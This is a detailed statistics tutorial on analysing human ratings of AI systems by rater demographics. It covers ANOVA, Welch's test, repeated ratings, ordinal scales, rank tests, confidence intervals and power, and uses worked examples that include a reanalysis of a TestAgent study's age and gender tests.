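
between-group sum of squares = the sum, over the groups, of n × (group mean − overall mean)²

within-group sum of squares = the sum, over all scores, of (score − its group's mean)²

F = (between-group sum of squares / (k − 1)) / (within-group sum of squares / (N − k))

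If the population means are equal, the numerator and denominator of F estimate the same variance, so F is usually near 1. Differences between the population means push F higher.

With two groups, F is the square of Student's t. In the fluency example, the overall mean is 3.986, so the between-group sum of squares is 31 × 0.114² + 19 × 0.186², or 1.06. F's numerator is this sum divided by k − 1, which is 1, and its denominator is the pooled variance, 0.704. F is therefore 1.06/0.704 = 1.51, which is the square of t = 1.23, and the p-value is again 0.23. Navarro and Foxcroft, in *On the relationship between ANOVA and the Student t-test*, give an example with 18 people in two therapy conditions, where F = 1.708 and p = 0.210. A Student's t-test on the same data would give a t of √1.708, or 1.31, and the same p-value.

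The age example uses invented mean scores for a panel with the same age bands as Yu and colleagues' volunteers. The overall mean is 3.954, and the standard deviation within the bands is 0.85.

| Age band | Raters | Mean score | Distance from overall mean | Raters × distance² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–18 | 5 | 4.4 | +0.446 | 0.995 |
| 18–30 | 23 | 4.0 | +0.046 | 0.049 |
| 30–40 | 10 | 3.9 | −0.054 | 0.029 |
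| 40–60 | 9 | 3.8 | −0.154 | 0.213 |
| 60–70 | 3 | 3.5 | −0.454 | 0.618 |

The last column adds up to 1.904, and dividing by k − 1 = 4 gives the numerator of F, 0.476. The denominator is 0.85² = 0.7225, so F = 0.476/0.7225 = 0.66. With k − 1 = 4 and N − k = 45 degrees of freedom, p = 0.62.

Eta squared, a common measure of effect size, is the between-group sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. The within-group sum is 45 × 0.7225 = 32.51, so eta squared is 1.904/(1.904 + 32.51), or 0.055. Age band therefore accounts for 5.5% of the variation in this sample. Eta squared tends to overstate differences in small samples with many groups. Sorting 50 people into five groups at random would give an average eta squared of 4/49, or about 8%, so 5.5% is not evidence of even a small real effect.

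Publishing the degrees of freedom also lets readers check how many scores a test used. Yu and colleagues omit them for age, but readers can estimate them from the F-statistics and p-values. With one score from each of 50 volunteers, the F of 2.12 for fluency would give p = 0.093, but the published p-value is 0.079. All four age results fit about 195 denominator degrees of freedom, which is what 200 scores in five groups would give. The paired t-tests similarly fit 99 degrees of freedom, or 100 pairs of scores, instead of the 49 that 50 pairs would give. Both figures would make sense if each volunteer had rated each system twice on every dimension, but Yu and colleagues do not mention this. If that happened, the tests treated repeated scores from one person as if they came from different people.

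### Very small groups

The youngest and oldest age bands in the example contain eight of the 50 raters but account for 85% of the between-group sum of squares. Their means are also the least certain. The standard error for the three oldest raters is 0.85/√3 = 0.49, so the 95% confidence interval for their population mean runs from about 2.5 to 4.5. If one of the three had scored a point higher, the band's mean would have been 3.83, slightly above that of the 40–60 band.

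Unequal variances distort ANOVA results more than t-test results, particularly when group sizes differ as much as 3 and 23. *One-Way ANOVA*, a technical paper from the statistical software company Minitab, reports simulations in which the classical test's false positive rate ranged from 2.7% to 22.8%, depending on the groups' sizes and standard deviations. The false positive rate of Welch's ANOVA with five groups stayed between 4.6% and 5.4%.

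Welch's ANOVA gives each group a weight w = n/s², so a group counts for more if it is large or its scores vary little. With W for the sum of the weights, and an overall mean that uses the same weights, the formulas are:

A = the sum, over the groups, of (1 − w/W)² / (n − 1)

F = (the sum of w × (group mean − overall mean)² / (k − 1)) / (1 + A × 2(k − 2)/(k² − 1))

second degrees of freedom = (k² − 1) / (3 × A)

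If the standard deviation within each age band in the example is 0.85, A is 0.813, F falls to 0.55 and p rises to 0.71. The second degrees of freedom drop from 45 to about 10. More than half of A comes from the band with three raters, because three scores give a very poor estimate of how much older people's scores vary.

This correction cannot make a group of three informative. If all three raters give a 4, their standard deviation is zero, and the test cannot run because the weight n/s² divides by zero. Delacre and colleagues (2020) recommend Welch's ANOVA in general, but the smallest group in their simulations had ten people. They warn that it loses control of false positives when scores are skewed and groups are small, meaning fewer than 50 people each for up to four groups and fewer than 100 each for more. None of the five age bands is close to 100. They suggest using tests that don't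 compare ordinary means, such as a test on trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest scores. *onewaytests 3* (Kasikci, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for comparing separate groups, with a web version for people who do not use R. But trimming helps little with three scores, so it is more practical to recruit more people in the small age bands or combine those bands with their neighbours.

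### Age bands and trends

Combining bands after seeing the scores creates a new problem, because the result depends on where the team draws the lines. The same 50 invented scores give different p-values under different groupings:

| How the team treats age | Test | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five bands | One-way ANOVA | 0.62 |
| Three bands: under 30, 30–40, over 40 | One-way ANOVA | 0.48 |
| Two bands: under 30 and over 30 | Student's t-test | 0.27 |
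| Five bands in order | Linear trend | 0.14 |

None of these is significant, but if the pattern were slightly stronger, some would be and others would not. A team could then pick the five bands to report no age effect, or the trend to report one. Teams should therefore choose the grouping before looking at the scores, ideally based on something outside the data, such as the ages at which the intended users use the product differently.

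The age bands must not overlap. Yu and colleagues' bands share their endpoints, so people aged exactly 18, 30, 40 or 60 fit in two of them. Labels such as 18–29 and 30–39 avoid this. Their bands also vary in width, from eight years for the youngest volunteers to 20 years for those between 40 and 60. A difference between a 41-year-old and a 59-year-old would count as variation within a group, which makes an age effect harder to detect.

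The trend test gives a much smaller p-value because it uses the order of the bands. A one-way ANOVA ignores order, so it would give the same F if the means of two equally large bands changed places. In the example, each band has a lower mean score than the one before. A linear trend test numbers the bands 1 to 5 and fits a straight line through the scores, weighting each band by its size. The line falls by 0.17 points per band and accounts for 1.61 of the between-group sum of 1.904. The ANOVA divides 1.904 by four degrees of freedom, but the trend test divides 1.61 by one. This gives F = 1.61/0.7225 = 2.2, with 1 and 45 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.14.

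Numbering the age bands 1 to 5 treats them as equally spaced. Using each band's midpoint in years (14, 24, 35, 50 and 65) instead makes little difference here (F = 2.1, p = 0.15), but it gives a more useful estimate. Scores fall by 0.13 points per decade of age, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.05. If the team recorded exact ages, it could fit the line to those instead of the bands.

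A trend test can miss a pattern that changes direction. If teenagers and people over 60 both rated a chatbot highly and those in between rated it poorly, the best-fitting straight line might be flat, but the ANOVA could detect the pattern. A team that expects scores to rise or fall steadily with age should plan a trend test, and a team with no expectation should plot the scores against age as well as testing them.

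Age is also correlated with education. Volunteers aged 10 to 18 almost certainly have no college degree, so if teenagers give higher scores, people without degrees will tend to as well. Separate tests for age and education cannot show which attribute is responsible, so a model that includes both is needed.

### Comparing particular groups after an ANOVA

A significant ANOVA shows that at least one population mean differs, but not which. To find out, researchers usually compare the groups in pairs, using a method that corrects for the number of comparisons. Tukey's method keeps the chance of any false positive among all the pairs at 5%, provided the groups have equal variances. The Games–Howell method is used when variances are unequal, but like Welch's test it relies on each group's own standard deviation, so it is unreliable for a group of three.

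In the age example, the largest gap is 0.9 points, between the youngest and oldest bands. Its standard error is 0.85 × √(1/5 + 1/3), or 0.62. Taken on its own, the comparison gives t = 1.45 and p = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.15. But the largest of ten gaps tends to be big just by chance. Tukey's method allows for this by widening the interval to about −0.9 to 2.7.

If the team had a reason to compare the youngest and oldest raters before collecting any data, it could use the narrower interval. Even that interval includes differences of more than two points on a scale with a range of four points. With five people in one group and three in the other, the team can learn almost nothing from the comparison about how teenagers and older people differ.

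### Raters outside two gender categories

Yu and colleagues list only men and women, and the two percentages add up to 100%. Readers cannot tell whether every volunteer identified as one or the other, or whether the form offered no other option, so a paper should state the options its form offered.

If a form offers more than two gender options, and raters fall into at least three of them, the test to use is an ANOVA. However, the third group is often too small to analyse. For example, if a panel has 30 men, 18 women and two non-binary raters, and the standard deviation is 0.85, the non-binary raters' mean has a standard error of 0.60 and a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 points either way. With only one non-binary rater, that group has no standard deviation, so Welch's ANOVA cannot run.

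When a study has too few non-binary raters to test as a group, some teams delete them, which discards valid ratings of the systems, or assign them to one of the two larger groups, which records something false about a person. Putting them in an "other" category with people who declined to answer is not much better, because the category's mean would not describe any real group. The team can instead compare men with women, state how many people that test leaves out, and keep everyone's ratings in the comparison between systems. To learn how non-binary people rate the product, it has to recruit more of them.

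It should also avoid publishing means for very small categories. The mean of a group of one is that person's score, and anyone who knows who took part may be able to tell whose it is.

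## Repeated ratings by one person and five-point scales

The tests in the previous section assume that every score is independent and that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. Rating data often violate both assumptions. Repeated scores from one person can make a p-value several times too small, while unequal steps more often change what the result means.

### Why 200 scores from 50 people are not 200 people

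Suppose 50 volunteers, 19 of them women, each rate four conversations for fluency. The 200 scores are not independent, because a generous volunteer will tend to score all four conversations high and a strict one all four low. Each additional score from the same person therefore partly repeats the earlier ones. To find out whether women in general rate lower than men, the team needs to recruit more women, since collecting more scores from the same 19 would help only a little.

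The correlation between two scores from the same rater, r, equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between raters. If r is 0, one of a rater's scores doesn't help predict another, and if r is 1, each rater gives the same score every time.

When a single score has variance s², the sum of m scores from one rater has variance m × s², plus r × s² for each of the m × (m − 1) ordered pairs of scores. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the rater's average:

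variance of one rater's average = (s²/m) × (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With independent scores the variance would be s²/m. The extra factor is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent scores that would estimate the mean equally well. For 50 raters with four scores each:

| r | Design effect | Effective sample size |
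|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 154 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 80 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 59 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 50 |

Collecting more scores from each person soon adds little information. At r = 0.5, 50 raters provide at most as much information as 50/0.5 = 100 independent scores, however many outputs they rate. A team with the budget for 200 scores would do better with 100 raters who give two each, which is equivalent to 133 independent scores. The native speakers who each rated 810 texts for the low-resource language study are an extreme case. Even if r were only 0.1, one speaker's 810 scores would provide about as much information about how speakers in general rate as single scores from ten people.

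A team can estimate r from its own data by running a one-way ANOVA that treats each rater as a group. If every rater gave m scores, the estimate is r = (F − 1)/(F + m − 1). With four scores per rater and F = 5, for example, r is 4/8 = 0.5.

### The sample size behind TestAgent's age tests

As the previous section noted, the age results published by Yu and colleagues fit about 200 scores, not one score from each of 50 volunteers. Anyone can check this, because the p-value of an ANOVA depends only on F and the two degrees of freedom. With five groups, the first is 4. If v is the second, then:

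x = v / (v + 4F)

p = x^(v/2) × (1 + (v/2) × (1 − x))

One score from each of 50 volunteers would give v = 50 − 5 = 45. For accuracy, F is 1.0218, so x = 45/49.087 = 0.9167 and p = 0.406. The published p-value is 0.3971. With 200 scores, v is 195, x is 0.9795 and p is 0.397. The other dimensions follow the same pattern:

| Dimension | F | Published p | p with 50 scores | p with 200 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
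| Accuracy | 1.0218 | 0.3971 | 0.406 | 0.397 |
| Fluency | 2.1243 | 0.079 | 0.093 | 0.079 |
| Speed | 2.0162 | 0.0936 | 0.108 | 0.094 |
| Interaction | 1.3827 | 0.2413 | 0.255 | 0.241 |

The gender and education results are also consistent with tests run on about 200 scores. For gender and accuracy, the published t of 1.34 gives p = 0.187 with 48 degrees of freedom, and rounding in t is too small to explain the published p of 0.1805. With 198 degrees of freedom, a t that rounds to 1.34 can give p = 0.1805.

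These calculations reproduce the number of scores but don't show where they came from, and the paper does not explain it. Each volunteer may have rated each system twice, but the counts would be the same if every row in the data file had been duplicated.

### What the mistake does to the results

When scores from the same rater are positively correlated, a test that ignores the correlation makes the standard error too small. If each rater gives four scores and the correlation between them is 0.5, the correct standard error is √2.5, or about 1.58, times the one the test uses.

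For gender and fluency, the absolute value of t was 1.49. Yu and colleagues gave no standard deviation. If it was 0.84 for single scores within each gender, as in the earlier invented example, the gap between the 124 scores from men and the 76 from women would be 0.18 points, with an apparent 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.42. If r is 0.5, the interval should instead run from about −0.21 to 0.57, and p should be about 0.35 instead of 0.14. For age and fluency, the same correction raises p from 0.079 to about 0.5.

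So a non-significant result usually stays non-significant once the mistake is corrected, because the correct p-value is even larger. However, the result rules out fewer possible differences than it seems to. The first interval would rule out a half-point gap between men and women, but the second would not.

Correcting for repeated ratings is more likely to change significant results. The paired test for accuracy gave p = 0.012, apparently from 100 pairs. If those were two pairs from each volunteer, with a correlation of 0.5 between a volunteer's two differences, p would be about 0.04. If they were 50 pairs entered twice, p would be about 0.08, and TestAgent's advantage in accuracy would no longer be significant. The other three paired results are strong enough to remain significant after either correction.

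Ignoring the correlation also produces false positives. With 50 raters, four scores each and r = 0.5, a t-test on all 200 scores would give a significant gender difference in about 22% of studies where none existed. For a one-way ANOVA across five age bands, the figure is about 45%.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found false positives at a similar rate when comparing systems. They had 60 annotators rate summaries for coherence and repetition, then fitted a statistical model that let annotators differ in harshness and in which system they preferred. They used the model to simulate studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When three annotators did all the rating, standard tests gave false positives in about 40% of simulated studies. With 60 annotators, the rate was still about 8%, above the intended 5%.

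The problem is potentially worse in a test for effects of raters' demographics. Each rater belongs to only one group, so a comparison of men with women includes differences in individual harshness, which largely cancel out when systems are compared and every annotator has rated all of them.

The mistake usually makes p too small, but the TestAgent study may be an exception. Imagine that every volunteer gave the questionnaire a 3 twice and TestAgent a 5 twice. All 50 volunteers would have the same average, 4, but each of the 200 scores would be a point above or below it. A test on the pooled scores would treat this gap between the systems as random variation among raters, which makes p too large. If Yu and colleagues pooled the two systems' scores, as the count of 200 suggests, the two errors have opposite effects on p, and the published figures do not show which was larger. A proper test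 might then find a group difference that theirs missed.

### One average per rater

The simplest fix is to average each rater's ratings of the system and run the t-test on those averages. With 50 volunteers, the test then has 48 degrees of freedom, however many conversations each person rated.

Averaging each person's scores keeps the useful information about the groups when everyone rated the same number of outputs. The differences among one person's scores show how variable that person is, but they provide little information about how men differ from women. If some people rated 40 outputs and others rated two, the averages based on two ratings are noisier, and a mixed-effects model can give them less weight.

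Averages per rater can still mislead if raters saw different outputs. Suppose one batch of outputs has an average quality of 4.2 and another has 3.8, and 80% of the men but only 20% of the women rate the better batch. The men's average would be 4.12 and the women's 3.88, a gap of 0.24 points even though both groups apply the same standards. Assigning batches at random prevents a systematic gap of this kind, but raters who share a batch will still have correlated averages.

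A team that has already collected the ratings can subtract each output's average score from its individual ratings, then average the differences for each rater. This works well when about the same proportion of men and women rated every output. In the example above, it would remove the false gap but also shrink a true gap of 0.5 points to 0.32, because each batch's average includes part of the difference between men and women. A mixed-effects model avoids this shrinkage by estimating the effects of raters and outputs together.

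Even if everyone rates the same outputs, the result of a test on raters' averages applies only to those outputs. Suppose a chatbot writes ten answers, two of them about football, and men rate those two higher than women do but rate the rest the same. The men's overall average will be higher. New raters scoring the same ten answers would probably show the same gap, but ratings of another ten answers from the same chatbot might show no gap.

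Psychologists call this the problem of treating stimuli as fixed, where a stimulus is whatever participants respond to. In work on tests of implicit attitudes, Wolsiefer cites a 1973 paper by Clark and explains that ignoring variation between stimuli limits a result to new participants who see exactly the same stimuli. Judd, Westfall and Kenny observe in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) that researchers seldom allow for this variation in their analysis, despite many warnings.

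In the TestAgent study, each volunteer had a different conversation, so chance differences in conversation quality were already part of the variation between volunteers. Averaging each volunteer's ratings into one score would therefore have been enough for a valid test of whether the groups' ratings differed.

### Whether the steps on a rating scale are equal

Ratings from 1 to 5 are *ordinal*, which means they are ordered categories. A 4 is better than a 3, but the gap in quality between them may differ from the gap between a 1 and a 2. Averaging the ratings treats the scale as an *interval* scale, one with equal steps, because a 5 and a 3 then count the same as two 4s.

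Most researchers who evaluate generated text assume that the steps between adjacent points on a rating scale are equal. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites an earlier review that found this assumption in 68 of 85 recent papers with rating or Likert scales. Strictly speaking, a Likert scale measures agreement with a statement, but many researchers use the name for any rating scale.

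Some researchers defend the practice. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), which asked people to rate descriptions of restaurants and similar texts, cited several earlier papers to justify reporting averages. In one of them, Norman (2010) wrote that researchers can use ordinary tests on such scales "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". The argument relies on decades of studies in which t-tests and ANOVAs kept roughly the right false positive rate on data that were far from normally distributed.

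Unequal steps between the scores also cannot by themselves create a difference between groups. If men would give each of the five scores as often as women would, the two population means are equal whatever numbers the team assigns to the categories, even 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reach the opposite conclusion. They looked at articles mentioning "Likert" in three leading psychology journals, and all those that analysed ordinal data treated it as interval data. They showed that this can produce false alarms, hide real effects and even reverse the order of two groups.

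An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. Suppose raters hold opinions on a continuous scale and report the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Opinions are normally distributed in both groups, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first group, and a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the second. The second group likes the system slightly more on average, but its average rating is 4.25, compared with 4.48 for the first group. This happens because many people in the second group hold opinions well above 5 and can only report 5, while few hold opinions so low that the limit of 1 raises their rating.

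If both groups' opinions had a mean of 4.5, their average ratings would be 4.48 and 4.13, so a large enough study would find a significant difference between groups that like the system equally. Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ratings does not solve the problem, and in this example the top of the scale would cut off the second group's highest opinions every time.

The two sides are partly discussing different null hypotheses. Unequal steps do no harm when the groups' whole distributions are identical, and Liddell and Kruschke's false alarms arise when the distributions differ. In the example, the second group gives lower ratings on average. The t-test correctly detects this difference, and its result is a false alarm only if it is read as a test of the underlying opinions.

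An evaluation team often cares about the ratings themselves, because a system's published average is an average of ratings. But if the team wants to claim that older people like the system less, it needs to consider whether the difference in ratings reflects a difference in opinion. This matters most when scores cluster near the top of the scale and one group's scores are much more spread out than another's.

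Treating the steps between scores as equal can also make a study less likely to detect real differences. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) treated ratings as normally distributed but called this an imperfect assumption. *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?* (Howcroft and Rieser, 2021) built on that work. It used existing datasets of human ratings to estimate how much raters and texts vary, then simulated comparisons of two systems, with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50 to 500 texts per system. An ordinal regression, which estimates where raters place the boundaries between scores, detected real differences more often than a model that assumed equal steps. It did about as well with 50 texts as the other model did with 100.

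The size of that advantage may not carry over to real ratings. Howcroft and Rieser generated their data with the same type of ordinal model that performed better, so the data were certain to fit its assumptions. Their simulations also compared systems rather than groups of raters. Still, teams can now run ordinal models without much effort, and a tutorial by Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) shows how in R.

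*Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (2021) argues that whether a scale is ordinal or interval should not by itself decide which tests are allowed, and that researchers may do better to examine whether each test's assumptions are plausible. This middle position suits most checks on raters. Judged by its assumptions, a t-test has a more serious fault if it treats 200 scores from 50 people as independent than if it uses a five-point scale.

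### What rank tests compare

Researchers who do not want to assume equal steps between points on the scale often use a test based on ranks. For two groups, this is the Mann–Whitney test, or Wilcoxon rank-sum test. It compares every member of the first group with every member of the second and counts how often the member of the first group has the higher score, counting a tie as half.

Suppose four men give the scores 5, 4, 4 and 3, and four women give 4, 3, 3 and 2. There are 16 pairs of a man and a woman. The man who gave a 5 scored higher than all four women. The two who gave a 4 each scored higher than three women and tied with one, and the man who gave a 3 scored higher than one woman and tied with two. Counting each tie as half, that makes 4 + 3.5 + 3.5 + 2 = 13 out of 16, or 81%. If men and women had the same distribution of scores, the expected figure would be 50%.

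The Kruskal–Wallis test extends the idea to three or more groups. It ranks all N scores from lowest to highest, giving tied scores the average of their ranks, and compares the groups' mean ranks:

H = 12 / (N × (N + 1)) × the sum, over the groups, of n × (group's mean rank − overall mean rank)²

Software adjusts H slightly for ties. If the k groups have the same distribution, H averages about k − 1, and larger values are evidence of a difference.

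A t-test or an ANOVA compares mean ratings, while these rank tests compare how often a person from one group gives a higher rating than a person from another. Suppose every man gives a system a 4, while 60% of women give it a 5 and 40% give it a 2. The men's mean is higher, at 4.0 against 3.8 for the women. But a randomly chosen woman gives a higher rating than a randomly chosen man 60% of the time, so the women's ratings are higher by the rank test. A team whose main result is an average should normally compare averages.

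Both kinds of test can give a misleading answer when one group has more extreme scores at both ends. Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, illustrate this with invented data on how often 100 Marines and 100 college students feel sad:

| Group | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marines | 40 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
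| Students | 5 | 12 | 19 | 44 | 20 |

With the answers numbered 1 to 5, the students' mean is 3.62 and the Marines' is 2.75. The students also score higher on a rank test, since a random student reports more sadness than a random Marine in 63% of pairs, counting ties as half. But more Marines than students report always being sad, so neither group is sadder across the whole scale. Schnuerch and colleagues recommend first checking whether one group is at least as likely as the other to score above each point on the scale. If it is, that group has the higher mean under any numbering that keeps the categories in order.

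Switching to ranks does not correct for repeated scores from the same person. A Mann–Whitney test on 200 scores from 50 people still treats them as if they came from 200 people. Steen and Markert found inflated false positives with both the t-test and a test that does not assume normal data. The team should average each rater's scores first and then rank the averages.

### Gender in a study of GPT-3 tweets

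The choice of test can change the apparent result completely. Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge whether tweets were true or false, and whether a person or the language model GPT-3 had written them. Participants also rated how easy they found each task, from 1 to 5, before and after the quiz. The researchers tested whether the results varied with gender, using both an ANOVA and a Kruskal–Wallis test:

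| Measure | ANOVA p | Kruskal–Wallis p |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets correctly judged true or false | 0.00004 | 0.26 |
| Confidence in spotting disinformation, before | 0.037 | 0.22 |
| Confidence in spotting AI-written tweets, before | 0.040 | 0.23 |
| Confidence in spotting AI-written tweets, after | 0.00005 | 0.034 |

On the first measure, the ANOVA gives overwhelming evidence of a gender difference, while the Kruskal–Wallis test on the same 697 scores gives almost none. This measure is a proportion of right answers, not a rating, but the two tests also gave conflicting results on two of the 1-to-5 confidence questions. Neither test found a significant gender difference on the remaining measures, which concern telling human tweets from AI tweets and confidence, after the quiz, in spotting disinformation.

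A few unusual scores in very small groups probably explain the disagreement. The published p-values and effect sizes are consistent with six gender categories, some of which may have contained only a few people. An ANOVA squares the distance between each group's mean and the overall mean, so one very low score can strongly affect the result. Suppose the scores had a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and the only person in one gender category got every tweet wrong. That person would account for 4.6% of the total variation, more than the 4.0% that the ANOVA attributed to gender.

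The Kruskal–Wallis test uses only ranks, so the same person counts as the lowest of 697 however far their score is below the next one. One person in a group of their own can add at most about 3 to H, which averages about 5 when six groups have the same distribution.

Spitale and colleagues judged significance by the Kruskal–Wallis test, so they did not report a link between gender and the ability to recognise false tweets. That was a sensible reading, but a team that runs both tests and chooses between them afterwards can report whichever result it prefers. It should name its main test before looking at the scores. If the other test disagrees, a plot of each group's scores will usually show why. Here, it would also show whether the difference was between men and women at all.

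## What a non-significant result does and does not show

In the invented fluency example, 31 men scored a chatbot 0.30 points higher on average than 19 women did, with p = 0.24. Because p is above 0.05, the data are compatible with equal means, but they are also compatible with many unequal means, some of which fit the data better.

### Reading the confidence interval

A t-test can test any hypothetical gap, not only zero. It subtracts that gap from the observed one, 0.30, and divides the result by the standard error, 0.25.

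| Hypothetical gap (men minus women) | t | p |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.99 | 0.055 |
| 0 | 1.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 | −1.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | −1.99 | 0.055 |
| 1.0 | −2.78 | 0.009 |

A gap of 0.6 points fits the data exactly as well as no gap, and a gap of half a point fits better. It is a mistake to accept equal means because p is above 0.05, since the same reasoning would justify accepting a half-point gap. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list this mistake among 25 common misreadings in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They point out that whenever a p-value is below 1, some other hypothesis is more compatible with the data than the one under test.

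The 95% confidence interval contains every gap that would give a p-value above 0.05. Here it runs from −0.21 to 0.81, which leaves open that:

- women score 0.2 points higher than men
- men and women score the same
- men score half a point higher than women
- men score 0.8 points higher, a gap about as large as the standard deviation within each group

The interval excludes a gap of a full point in either direction, so the result is informative. But if the team wrote that "men and women rated fluency alike", it would be choosing one possibility from this list and ignoring the others.

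Greenland and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the interval. The 95% is how often the method would capture the true gap over many studies, if its assumptions hold, not the probability that this particular interval contains it. Compatibility with the data also changes gradually at the interval's edge, so a gap of 0.82 is barely less compatible than one of 0.80. If the scores came from repeated ratings that the test treated as independent, the interval is usually too narrow.

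### Why p is not the probability of equal means

The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the means are equal, so it cannot be the probability that they are equal. To calculate that probability, a team would need to say how likely equal means were before the study, and how large the gap would be if the means differed.

Suppose men and women have the same mean rating in half of all populations, and men's mean is 0.25 points higher (about 0.3 standard deviations) in the other half. With 31 men and 19 women, 95% of studies of the first kind and 83% of studies of the second would give a non-significant result. Of the non-significant studies, 95/(95 + 83), or 53%, would come from populations with equal means. A non-significant result therefore raises the probability of equal means from 50% to 53%.

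The size of the observed gap is more informative than non-significance alone, and here it favors a real difference. A gap of 0.30 is about twice as likely if the true gap is 0.25 as if it is zero, so the probability of equal means falls from a half to about a third. Under these starting assumptions, the non-significant result is weak evidence that the groups differ.

Other assumptions would change these probabilities, but the p-value would still be 0.24. A large p-value alone is therefore not evidence that two groups agree.

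### Medical trials that found "no difference"

Medical researchers have made the same mistake with more serious consequences. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) object to calling a trial "negative" when it finds no significant difference between treatments. They describe a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins that enrolled only 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. If the difference the researchers were looking for had existed, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a significant result, which is the same chance a test at the 0.05 level has when there is no difference.

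The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Yet their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

Small studies can also miss a real effect repeatedly. Altman and Bland cite an overview of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Together, the 24 trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%, but only five had found a significant effect individually. According to Altman and Bland, doctors took a long time to recognise the value of streptokinase because most of the individual results were not significant.

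### What a panel of 50 can detect

Power is the probability that a test gives a significant result when a difference of a stated size exists. For a t-test, it depends on the size of the difference in standard deviations, d, and on the number of people in each group. The t-statistic will on average be about:

expected t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 31 men and 19 women, the standard error of the difference between their mean ratings is 0.29 standard deviations. If the true difference is 0.3 standard deviations, the expected t is about 1.03, but the result is significant only if t is at least 2.01 away from zero. Because t varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 1, about 17% of such studies would find a significant difference.

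The table gives the power for other differences. It also gives the number of raters needed for 80% power, a conventional target, when the groups are the same size. The second column assumes a standard deviation of 0.84 points, as in the fluency example.

| True difference (standard deviations) | In points | Power with 31 men and 19 women | Raters per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 10% | 394 |
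| 0.3 | 0.25 | 17% | about 175 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 39% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 77% | 26 |
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 92% | 17 |

The smallest difference this panel can detect with 80% power is 0.83 standard deviations, or 0.7 points. Detecting a difference of d standard deviations with the same power takes roughly 16/d² raters per group, so halving the difference quadruples the number of raters needed.

Adding raters to the larger group raises power much less than adding them to the smaller one. Even with an unlimited number of men, a study with 19 women could not detect a difference below 0.64 standard deviations with 80% power, because the women's mean would be just as uncertain.

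Comparisons between age bands have far less power. With five raters aged 10 to 18 and three aged 60 to 70, a direct comparison has 80% power only if the two population means differ by about 2.1 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is 0.85, that is 1.8 points on a scale whose ends are four points apart. An ANOVA across all five bands also has little power. If the population means fell steadily from 4.4 among teenagers to 3.5 among people over 60, as in the invented age example, the ANOVA would be significant in only about one study in five.

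Few evaluation teams seem to do this calculation before they recruit. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long texts written by language models, and found that researchers very rarely used power analysis to choose a sample size.

Older work on statistical power in this field mostly concerns comparisons between systems and whether enough texts were rated. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined 117 comparisons from a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 items or fewer. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* concludes that most typical designs for rating studies are too small to detect small differences between models. A test for differences between groups of raters needs more raters, so adding texts would not solve the problem. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level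 Annotator Modeling* (2026) warns that a team will also overestimate its power if it treats every score as independent.

### Power calculated after the study

After a non-significant result, some researchers calculate their test's power. They assume the observed gap is the true one and work out how often a study of the same size would detect it. Popular statistical software, including SPSS, reports this "observed power". These researchers reason that a non-significant result supports the null hypothesis if the power was high.

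Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, show that observed power can't help interpret a non-significant result, because the p-value completely determines it. If p is exactly 0.05, the observed t-statistic is right at the significance threshold. If the true effect equalled the observed one, a repeat of the study would exceed that threshold about half the time, so the observed power is about 50%. A larger p-value means lower observed power. In the fluency example, p = 0.24 corresponds to observed power of about 22%. For an ordinary t-test, a clearly non-significant result therefore never has high observed power, and calculating that power gives the team no information beyond the p-value.

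Judging non-significant results by their observed power also ranks the evidence in the wrong order. In Yu and colleagues' t-tests, the test for gender and fluency had p = 0.1372, which corresponds to observed power of about 32%. The test for education and interaction had p = 0.7653, which corresponds to observed power of about 6%. Someone who trusted observed power would conclude that the fluency test gave better evidence of no difference, although its data fit the null hypothesis less well.

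A non-significant result does not rule out a difference that would matter, even when the test had high power to detect it. In the fluency example, the test had about 87% power to detect a gap of 0.8 points, so a gap of that size would probably have produced a significant result. But 0.8 lies inside the confidence interval, so the data do not rule it out. The power calculation ignores the gap that the study observed, which was 0.30 points in the same direction.

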